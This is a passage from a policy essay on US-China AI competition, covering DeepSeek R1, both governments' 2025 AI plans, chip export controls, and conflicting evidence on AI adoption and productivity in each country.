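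Aschenbrenner also doubts that any treaty would hold. He contrasts AI with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a cheater who built a few hundred more would have gained almost nothing. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a cheater could gain that lead by secretly restarting a training programme. Rendall and colleagues accept much of this. They are unsure whether states would tolerate the inspections an agreement would need, and they expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would be much harder to monitor than giant data centres.

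Aschenbrenner instead proposes that the United States first secure a clear lead, then offer China a deal that includes non-interference, shared benefits and common safety rules. He says this is how America handled nuclear weapons, but the history is less encouraging than he suggests. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused and tested its own in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the two rivals negotiated together, came in 1968. China would also have to trust the United States to keep a promise of non-interference that China could no longer enforce.

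The plan also depends on the American government using its lead to make AI safer. Hegseth's January 2026 memo to the armed forces suggests it would not. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI pursue the goals people intend.

Rendall and colleagues put more hope in sharing safety research, which requires no inspections. Neither country wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence, so each gains by telling the other how to prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

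## DeepSeek and the two national strategies of 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a 2024 exam for top American high school mathematics students, and that o1 solved 79.2%. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let anyone download its model and explained how it was made.

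The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two attempts to train a reasoning model. In the first, DeepSeek rewarded a general language model for correct answers and left it to find its own way of reasoning. The model reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. In the second, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable examples. It then rewarded correct answers as before, trained the model on selected good answers, and finished with another round of rewards for being helpful and harmless.

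The cost attracted as much attention as the scores. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released a month earlier. It reported that V3's final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It later reported that the extra training that produced R1 cost $294,000. The $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said at the time, so a competitor starting from nothing could not have matched the result for that price. Investors nevertheless questioned whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed, and on 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

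The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and senators including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, made the same comparison. As in 1957, a rival that Americans had thought was far behind had nearly caught up. DeepSeek had also done so with H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the export controls of 2022. But Americans could learn little from R1 about how many Chinese firms were using AI, just as they could learn little from Sputnik about Soviet factories.

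People drew different lessons from R1. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies", according to Transformer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favored stricter chip controls and described DeepSeek as "beholden to an authoritarian government", Axios reported. Others thought R1 proved that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to do more with less. R1 alone could not settle whether controls worked, because Nvidia had legally sold H800s to China until October 2023, so the model tested the original rules more than the stricter ones that replaced them.

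### The American plan

Trump launched *Winning the Race*, the White House's AI plan, on 23 July 2025, declaring that America had started the AI race and would win it. The plan groups its recommendations to federal agencies under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

The part on innovation comes closest to Ding's account. In the plan's full text, the White House writes that the bottleneck is not necessarily the supply of AI tools but "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations. It singles out healthcare and blames distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards. Apart from cutting regulation, which a later section covers, it proposes that:

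- regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration set up places where firms can test AI tools quickly if they share the results;
- the government's standards institute help industries such as healthcare, energy and agriculture agree on standards, and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks;
- employers be able to pay for workers' AI training tax-free;
- start-ups and universities be able to buy computing time on short contracts, as traders buy commodities;
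- the armed forces and intelligence agencies regularly compare their use of AI with that of rival countries.

On infrastructure, the White House wants to exempt many data centres from environmental review, offer federal land for them, keep existing power stations open, and train more electricians and air-conditioning technicians. In diplomacy, it wants to export American AI, enforce chip controls more strictly, press allies to adopt similar controls, and resist Chinese influence in international bodies. The aim, according to the plan's official summary, is to turn America's lead in chips, models and data centres into "an enduring global alliance".

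The plan describes the problem of slow adoption well but does less to solve it. Under most of its adoption measures, agencies would hold meetings, study the matter or redirect existing money, and the plan sets no target for how many firms should use AI. The training it describes in most detail is for people who will build and maintain data centres, and that training would add little to what Ding calls skill infrastructure.

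Exports received more concrete support. The same day, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), an order that created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages, which must include chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. For example, a group might offer a country a data centre full of American chips, a model to run on them, and software for its hospitals. The government supports the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. One of the order's stated purposes is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

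In the Trump administration, "diffusion" came to mean this sale of American technology abroad. Several officials doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, the White House AI adviser who had defined winning as market share, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is not close, it is easier to judge the race by how much of the world uses American products. But foreign sales mainly benefit American chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers, which is the kind of gain the leading-sector account emphasises. They do not directly make American hospitals or factories more productive.

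### One premise, opposite chip policies

The belief that the United States must beat China has supported both strict and lenient chip policies. In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, describes exceptions for low-risk sales to trusted partners. The rule also included the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. A worldwide rule would have made it harder for Chinese companies to buy or rent the chips through third countries. Axios reporters wrote that month that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

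Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The administration was still strict with China, and in April it had stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 there, even though the chip was designed to comply with export limits. The May announcement also warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models.

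Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration allowed H20 sales again three months after stopping them. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 under BIS's 2022 formula, more than three times that year's licence threshold.

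Sacks argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Nvidia called export controls "misguided", and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among others, opposed strengthening them. Anthropic wanted tighter controls. As in Amodei's exchange with Krishnan, supporters of tighter controls were thinking of a race to reach AGI first, and opponents of a competition for customers.

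They also disagreed about whether China would stay dependent on American chips if it could buy them. China's own restrictions are evidence that it would not. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China began letting in limited numbers under its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first went to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside mainland China. By then, Chinese-made chips dominated the domestic market. Sacks's argument is weaker if the Chinese government limits the country's dependence on American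 chips even when Washington will sell them. However, Chinese companies can still train models on chips they keep abroad.

In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records, showing that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had requested, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. It was unclear how many chips had arrived. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three anonymous sources in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

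Critics turned the race argument against the administration. Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China could exploit. Schumer and other Senate Democrats had made chip controls an issue during Xi Jinping's September visit, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia also faced a scandal because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

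The scandal helped three chip measures get into the annual defence bill (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December 2026, and the House had not yet voted on it. The bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. It would also require companies to track their chips and get licences for remote access to them, and push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the United States still licenses case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The bill would therefore leave room to sell older chips to China. In July, China had denounced the plan to include the measures as a threat to global supply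 chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

In August 2025, a month after the American plan, China's State Council published its own, called AI Plus. Premier Li Qiang had introduced the initiative in March 2024, modelling it on Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries. AI Plus covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Meta-Guide's *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition* lists its targets:

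| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents |
| 2030 | Over 90% adoption, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
| 2035 | A fully "intelligent" economy and society |

These targets are more definite than anything in the American plan, but it is unclear what officials will count as adoption. A phone with an AI assistant could count toward the 70% target as much as a factory that has reorganised its work around AI. American factories that began by buying a single large electric motor had adopted electricity in the same superficial sense.

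Local governments carry out much of China's strategy. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises a working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, who describe China as an "investor-state". Central targets become local mandates, and more than 2,000 government funds invest in industries such as chips and robots. For example, the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in UBTECH, a Shenzhen robot maker, to bring its robots into the city's car industry. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant reportedly made its first robot of a new model in June 2025 and its thousandth that December, which shows how quickly a city can help create a factory. But the number of robots made is easier to measure than their effect on carmakers' productivity. UBTECH has also spent an average of 62% of its revenue on research, so it probably still depends on investors.

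Scott Singer warned in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that this approach could be wasteful, because cities copy one another and many are short of money. The government has already had to deal with this problem in data centres. Local governments had been building them with little idea of demand or electricity supply, so the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, centralises control over where they go (Osaji, 2026, *China Is Running a Different AI Race*). China is also building a national computing network so that companies can use spare capacity in existing data centres.

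Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, was more worried that AI Plus would succeed too quickly. AI could take the jobs that graduates of good universities expect, and first-year students could find their field transformed before they finished their degrees. Families accept China's highly competitive university entrance exam partly because it offers a route to a good job, so Singer thinks mass graduate unemployment could threaten social stability. Officials are aware of the danger, and AI Plus itself calls for assessments of the risks to employment. Singer presents this as a scenario and accepts that AI may also create new kinds of office work. If he is right, the Chinese government has a reason to slow adoption that does not appear in its targets.

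China also wants customers abroad. AI Plus promotes open-weight models and international cooperation, and in 2024 the foreign ministry announced a programme to share AI models and expertise with developing countries. Low prices help attract foreign customers. Osaji put Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese model, at about $1.71 per million tokens, against about $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both governments want to export AI and to see it used at home, but China has set targets for domestic use, while the United States has put more effort into exports. Colin Kahl, who divides the rivalry into several contests, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that a lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the others.

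### Whether China is trying to build AGI

Americans who argue for speed assume that China wants AGI too, but China's published plans give little support for this. AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Chinese developers also have much less money. Chan testified that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Transformer reported that Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, had raised about $2 billion in total.

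China has not gathered its best chips in a few places to train frontier models, as a government determined to reach AGI soon probably would. The Five-Year Plan centralises decisions about where data centres go, but the national network is meant to spread spare computing capacity among many users. The limits on H200 imports also suggest that China does not expect AGI within a few years, since a government that did would want the best chips it could buy. But officials might have limited imports because they think a strong Chinese chip industry matters more in the long run, including for AGI.

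The evidence about the companies is stronger. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. They may not mean what Americans do by this, since the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and some prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. But DeepSeek's R1 was close to the best American models, so at least that company has to be taken seriously.

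Official language is harder to interpret. The Five-Year Plan says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer reads as cautious wording that commits the government to no particular approach. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, had already called for attention to general AI in April 2023. In November 2026 an essay in the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This suggests that some people in the Party take superintelligence seriously, but not that they want to build it. Fear can still lead a government to pursue a technology, as it led an American commission to propose a Manhattan Project for AGI.

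China's emphasis on applications may partly reflect its AI industry's limited compute and capital. In *China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings article of March 2026, Chan wrote that Chinese developers were racing for efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He attributed this both to these limits and to Beijing's priorities. A supporter of export controls could therefore argue that the controls are keeping China from racing to AGI, and that more chips would change its plans. However, the State Council was already emphasising hospitals, factories and public services in 2017, five years before the controls, so lack of compute probably reinforces a preference that Chinese officials already had.

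The public evidence therefore suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, with less money and compute than their American rivals, while their government promotes AI in general and has no visible programme to reach AGI first. A secret programme is possible, but it would need a very large number of advanced chips, which are scarce in China. The government's restraint is only partly reassuring, because DeepSeek matched o1 within about four months without a national AGI programme. An American company deciding how careful to be will consider how close DeepSeek is as well as what Beijing plans.

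## Who uses AI more: the evidence to late 2026

The Chinese government wants the whole economy to use AI. In early 2023, Ding gave a well-known reason to doubt that it could manage this, arguing that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Most of his evidence dates from before ChatGPT. The newer evidence is mixed, partly because no two organisations count users the same way.

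### Ding's case for a diffusion deficit

Ding made the argument to the USCC, the commission that later asked Congress for an AGI programme. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) divided the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, which a United Nations agency publishes, into two groups. The first measures a country's ability to invent and includes the quality of its three best universities and the research budgets of its three biggest corporate spenders. The second measures its ability to spread technology and includes links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings for 2020, so a lower number is better.

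| | Average rank, inventing | Average rank, spreading |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

China ranked close behind the United States at inventing technology but 20 places behind it at spreading the use of technology. Ding concluded that people who judged China by its patents and research spending were overrating it, as others had once overrated the Soviet Union.

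Part of the gap comes from the choice of indicators. Ranking countries by their three best universities tends to favour large countries, which have more universities to choose from, while measuring links between businesses and universities does not. The United States, which is also large, drops 15 places between the two columns, but China drops 33, so size is probably not the whole explanation.

Ding's other indicators were closer to the everyday use of technology. Ding's later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, repeated most of them and added figures on cloud computing, which means renting computing power and software over the internet. Many firms get access to AI this way.

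| Indicator | China | United States | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| World rank in access to and use of digital technology | 83rd | 16th | 2017 |
| Firms using cloud computing | Less than half the American rate | Over 85% | 2018 |
| AI papers written jointly by company and university researchers | Less than half the American number | Most in the world | 2015–2019 |
| Universities able to train AI engineers | 29 | 159 | 2020–2021 |

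He also cited a 2020 study in which fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had started using data to predict demand, improve designs or run their supply chains. He accepted that China had spread some technologies very fast, including mobile payments and high-speed rail, but thought they were exceptions.

The count of universities matters most to Ding's theory because it concerns skill infrastructure. Ding distrusted simple totals of computer science graduates, in which China does well, because they ignore the quality of teaching. He therefore counted only universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. By that test, the United States had one suitable university for every 2 million people and China had one for every 49 million. The test is an odd choice, though, because Ding credits American success in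 his history to ordinary engineering schools that did little advanced science, and conference papers are a sign of advanced science. A Chinese college could fail the test even if it taught students to apply AI competently.

Ding also gave reasons to expect slow adoption in China. Large state-owned companies were reluctant to let outside cloud providers hold their data. Rules that keep data inside China, and the blocking of foreign websites, made foreign cloud services hard for small firms to use. In April 2023 the government proposed requiring AI developers to verify that their training data was true, which is close to impossible for text collected from the whole internet. It later relaxed some of the proposed requirements. The labour ministry estimated that the country was short of 5 million people with AI skills.

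In the later essay Ding kept the claim but acknowledged that some Chinese models had overtaken Western competitors on certain tests, and that slow adoption was not only a Chinese problem. In a six-country survey from April 2024, 7% of Americans and 1% of Japanese said they used ChatGPT every day.

The main problem with Ding's case is now the age of its data. The ranking in digital technology was already five years old when he testified, and it mostly measures things like household internet access. China's education ministry approved a degree in AI in 2018, and universities quickly adopted it. A student who enrolled in 2019 would have graduated in 2023, after the period covered by Ding's count of universities. The figures show a real weakness in China around 2018, but later evidence is needed to tell whether it has lasted.

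### People

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, publishes the official count of Chinese AI users. Microsoft publishes the most widely quoted international comparison, which gives the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. (Generative AI produces text, images or other content, as chatbots do.)

| | China, official count | Share of all Chinese | Microsoft: China, aged 15–64 | Microsoft: US, aged 15–64 |
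|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Second half of 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 16.3% | 28.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | – | – | 16.4% | 31.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Over 700 million | Over 50% | – | 33.0% |

China's official count of generative AI users has risen quickly. The Star's *China's generative AI users double to 515 million* (2025) reported that it grew by 266 million in the first half of 2025, when DeepSeek became famous. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gave the figure for December 2025. In September 2026, CNNIC announced that the count had passed 700 million, according to 郑 (2026), *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* ("China's generative AI users pass 700 million"). A Xinhua article with the same title (王, 2026) described that number as an estimate. By this count, China has about twice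 as many generative AI users as the United States has people.

Microsoft's figures give a very different impression. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (Microsoft, 2026) puts the share of working-age people using AI in China below the world average of 17.8% and slightly below India's. China's share barely moved in early 2026. The American share was nearly twice China's and had reached 33.0% by the second quarter, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's next release by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

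The United States also ranks modestly on this measure. It was 24th in late 2025 and 21st in 2026, behind the United Arab Emirates (70.1%), Singapore, most of Western Europe and South Korea. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* treats the US ranking as evidence that leading in invention and infrastructure does not by itself bring wide adoption. On Microsoft's figures, the United States could be the country with a diffusion deficit. Adoption also varies considerably within the country, according to the state and county breakdown in Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*.

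The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025, just below the American level, to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft gives three reasons: government policy, an April 2025 craze for cartoon-style pictures made with ChatGPT, and models that had become much better at Korean. On South Korea's university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had scored 16, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Better models from an American company therefore helped South Koreans overtake Americans in the share of people using AI. This case shows that better invention speeds up adoption, but the adopters need not live in the inventing country.

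### Why the figures for China disagree

Three percentages for China in late 2025 seem to contradict one another. CNNIC put the share of people using generative AI at 42.8%, Microsoft put it at 16.3%, and The Decoder reported a figure of 89% from Microsoft's data.

| Figure | What it measures | Out of whom | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.8% | People who use generative AI | Everyone in China, including babies | CNNIC, a Chinese state body |
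| 16.3% | People who used certain AI websites and apps | People aged 15 to 64 | Microsoft, from its own products |
| 89% | DeepSeek's share of the market | The AI use that Microsoft can observe | Microsoft |

The 89% is the easiest figure to explain because it is DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market, not the share of people who use AI. If it counts people, then about 16 of every 100 working-age Chinese used AI, and about 14 of those 16 used DeepSeek. Even by the official figures, 89% is more than twice China's adoption rate.

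The 42.8% and the 16.3% also have different denominators, but this does not explain the gap between them. The 602 million users in the official count are 42.8% of all Chinese people and about 53.5% of China's 1.125 billion internet users. China has roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64, the group Microsoft uses. If every AI user were in that group, the share would be 62%. Some users are under 15 or over 64, so the true share must be lower, but using Microsoft's age group for the official count still widens the gap.

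The gap therefore comes from the method of counting. Microsoft starts with anonymous data from its own products on which AI tools people use, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure covers only selected websites and apps, leaves out AI that companies have built into other software, and has thin coverage in parts of China. Its *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) describes the figures as usage on Microsoft platforms scaled up to a whole country. This method is reasonable for Norway, where many people work on Windows computers and use ChatGPT, but it probably works less well in China, where people do much more on their phones and use Chinese apps.

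Microsoft must be missing many Chinese AI users. Its 16.4% estimate for early 2026 implies about 160 million, but ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone had over 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). Companies often overstate user numbers by counting accounts or devices instead of people. Even if half of Doubao's users were duplicates, it would still have more users than Microsoft estimates for all AI products together. DeepSeek's 89% share is also hard to reconcile with Doubao's size.

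CNNIC's count is probably too high. It includes anyone who has tried AI a few times, it relies partly on estimates, and the government that pays for it has a target of 70% adoption by 2027. But surveys also give much higher figures than Microsoft's in the United States, where there is no such target. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, roughly double Microsoft's US figure for that half-year. Some of the gap between CNNIC's and Microsoft's figures therefore comes from asking people about their use rather than observing their devices.

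The two surveys make a fairer comparison. If nine in ten of China's 602 million users were aged 15 to 64, about 56% of that age group used AI in December 2025, almost the same as the American result four months earlier. The nine in ten is a guess, and the surveys asked different questions, so the real gap could be several points either way. The two countries were probably roughly level in the share of people who use AI at all, and Microsoft's figures do not justify concluding that Americans are twice as likely to use it.

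### Firms and factories

Firms' use of AI matters more for Ding's argument. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported by *Fortune* in December 2026, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In China, CNNIC says that over 30% of manufacturers "above designated size" were using AI in June 2026. This official category covers firms with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million).

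These two numbers do not show that Chinese firms are ahead, because they cover different kinds of firms. The American survey covers employers in every industry, and nearly nine in ten of them have fewer than 20 staff. The Chinese figure leaves out small firms, as well as shops, restaurants and offices of every size. Large firms adopt most technologies first, so leaving out small ones can greatly raise the measured rate. For example, if half of large firms and a fifth of small ones use AI, and a tenth of firms are large, the national rate is 23%, but counting only the large firms would give 50%.

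The Chinese figure is more useful as a sign of change. CNNIC says AI is used at nearly every stage of manufacturing, from design to inspection and maintenance, and in heavy industries such as steel and electricity. In his later essay, Ding quoted a Chinese technology outlet that saw an "impassable chasm" between large AI models and their use in industry. If almost a third of larger manufacturers now use some form of AI, many have crossed that chasm. But the figure could include a firm with one camera that checks for defects as well as one that has reorganised its production.

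China now clearly leads the United States in adopting industrial robots, which Ding counted among the technologies that Chinese firms were slow to adopt. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence*, which summarises Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. China also has more robots per manufacturing worker, so its lead is not just a result of having far more factories than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 187 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in China in 2019, compared with 228 in the United States. In 2023 it counted 470 in China and 295 in the United States.

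Most of these robots are not AI in the current sense of the word. A typical one repeats a fixed movement, such as a weld, thousands of times a day. Their spread is evidence about the capacity Ding described, the ability of ordinary factories to install new equipment and keep it running. It also matters for AI because a factory with many programmable machines has more for AI to control. CNNIC expects Chinese companies to make over 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026, and counted more than 400 models for sale in the first half of the year. These figures measure production, but Ding would want to know how many of the robots do useful work for their buyers.

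USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper, argues that open-weight models help Chinese industry by making it cheap to deploy AI in factories, logistics networks and robots. A firm that downloads a free model pays only for the computers to run it and the engineers to adapt it. Engineers are scarcer than computers if Ding is right about skills. The obstacles he described in his later essay included the high cost of adapting general models to particular industrial tasks and firms' difficulty in telling which of the many available models was best for them. Free models don't make that choice easier and may make it harder.

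### Chinese models abroad

DeepSeek's use abroad is easier to interpret than its share of the Chinese market. Microsoft found that the chatbot was popular in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus in 2025, and that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. It had little success in North America and Europe, or in countries such as Israel and South Korea where people were already satisfied with American products.

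DeepSeek may have a strong position among African AI users, but most Africans don't yet use a chatbot, so its use there can still be small even at two to four times the rate elsewhere. Microsoft estimates that about one in ten working-age Nigerians and fewer than one in eleven working-age Kenyans used any AI product in early 2026. Its figures for Africa are rough because it assigns a regional average to countries where it has too little data. Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and nine other West African countries all have exactly the same share, 10.1%.

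Explanations of this success differ. Microsoft emphasises that DeepSeek is free and needs no credit card, and that Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it in Africa through partnerships with telephone networks. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND study of chatbot use around the world, doubt that price matters much, because most American chatbots also have a free version and most users never notice that one country's models cost more to run. They also doubt that diplomacy affects which chatbot people use, although China talks to more governments about AI than the United States does, and does so earlier.

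Access explains the pattern better than price or diplomacy. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, Iran, Cuba or Belarus, so DeepSeek had little American competition there. Chinese AI succeeded in those countries partly because American companies and their government decided not to sell. In most of Africa, by contrast, ChatGPT is available, and the Chinese companies' partnerships may well have helped there. American models used to have an advantage in language, but Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models had largely caught up.

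Chatbot use is also only part of the market. Software developers pay for models by the token, and CNNIC reported in September 2026 that the six most-used models on a global ranking of such usage were all Chinese. These rankings tend to cover developers who reach many models through one marketplace and switch to whatever is cheapest. Customers that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, such as a bank, do not appear on them. The rankings are good evidence that Chinese models are popular with cost-conscious developers, but not that Chinese companies have won most of the world's business. Chan's testimony that American companies earn far more from their models suggests that Chinese companies have not.

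Nobody can count all the users of an open-weight model, because a company can download one and run it on its own computers without telling anyone. Figures based on chatbots or paid tokens therefore understate the use of Chinese models, perhaps by a lot. This freedom also limits what China gains, because a Brazilian firm that runs a downloaded Chinese model pays nothing to the company that made it, and the productivity gain goes to Brazil. China may still benefit if developers who learn to use Chinese models go on to buy Chinese cloud services, or if engineers abroad find and fix problems in the models. Microsoft judges that open-source AI can extend Chinese influence where Western companies cannot easily operate. That political benefit would matter to Sacks, who wanted the world to use American technology, but it matters little on Ding's account of economic power.

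### Depth of use

A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month and an engineer whose AI agents write code all day each count as one user. In his later essay, Ding similarly warned against confusing casual experiments with serious adoption.

In CNNIC's 2026 survey, 76% of Chinese AI users said they asked AI questions. Smaller shares used it for pictures or video (47.8%), for text (37.6%), and for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides (32.5%). The last group would be about 230 million people, equal to nearly a third of China's workforce of around 730 million, though it presumably includes students. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 37% of working-age Americans used generative AI for work in August 2025. The survey questions differ too much to show which country is ahead, but the results suggest that using AI at work is common in both and that most of China's AI users don't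 use it for office tasks.

AI use in China is becoming more intensive. CNNIC reported that people used general AI assistants and office AI tools more than twice as often as a year earlier. Businesses are probably responsible for much of the growth in tokens. Doubao processes over 180 trillion tokens a day, which would be about 470,000 for each of its monthly users. That is the length of several novels, so most of the text must pass between computers, as when a company's software sends customers' messages to a model or an agent works through a long task. Token counts are therefore a better guide than user numbers to how much work AI does. But wasteful programs and models that reason at length also use more tokens, so twice as many tokens does not mean twice as much useful work.

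Programmers seem to be the heaviest users of AI. Microsoft, which owns the code-sharing site GitHub, reported that developers there uploaded code changes 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year before. AI agents were involved in 83,000 of the code changes that developers accepted into shared projects in May 2025, and in 2.3 million in March 2026. This growth shows how fast AI use can deepen in a trade where workers are skilled and can easily check the results. The figures are worldwide, and many Chinese programmers use other sites, so they do not show which country's programmers use AI more.

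### Productivity

Ding's theory is about productivity, where the evidence on who leads is weakest. High use does not guarantee large productivity gains. By Microsoft's measure, 47.8% of working-age people in France used AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3% in the United States, but few people expect AI to make France overtake the United States soon.

The gain from AI depends on how many workers use it and how much time it saves each of them. If half of one country's workers use AI and save 1% of their hours, the country saves 0.5% of its total hours. If 30% of another country's workers use it and save 4%, that country saves 1.2%, more than twice as much. Most of the available statistics count users and don't measure the time they save.

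China has reason to want such gains. In his later essay, Ding cited estimates that its output for a given amount of labour and capital grew by 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and by 0.7% a year in the decade after it. By another estimate, it fell by 0.5% a year from 2010 to 2017. Other countries slowed down too, but China is still much poorer than the United States, and slow growth at this stage could prevent it from catching up. The official user count doubled in 2025, too recently to affect these estimates.

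In the United States, early evidence of AI's effects comes from software. Microsoft reports that employment of software developers rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and was about 4% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. It attributes the growth to AI making software cheaper to write, so that companies order more of it and need more people. That would be a real gain in productivity. But other reasons for hiring, such as the rush to build AI products, could also explain the figures, and Microsoft, which sells AI tools to programmers, says it is too early to settle the matter.

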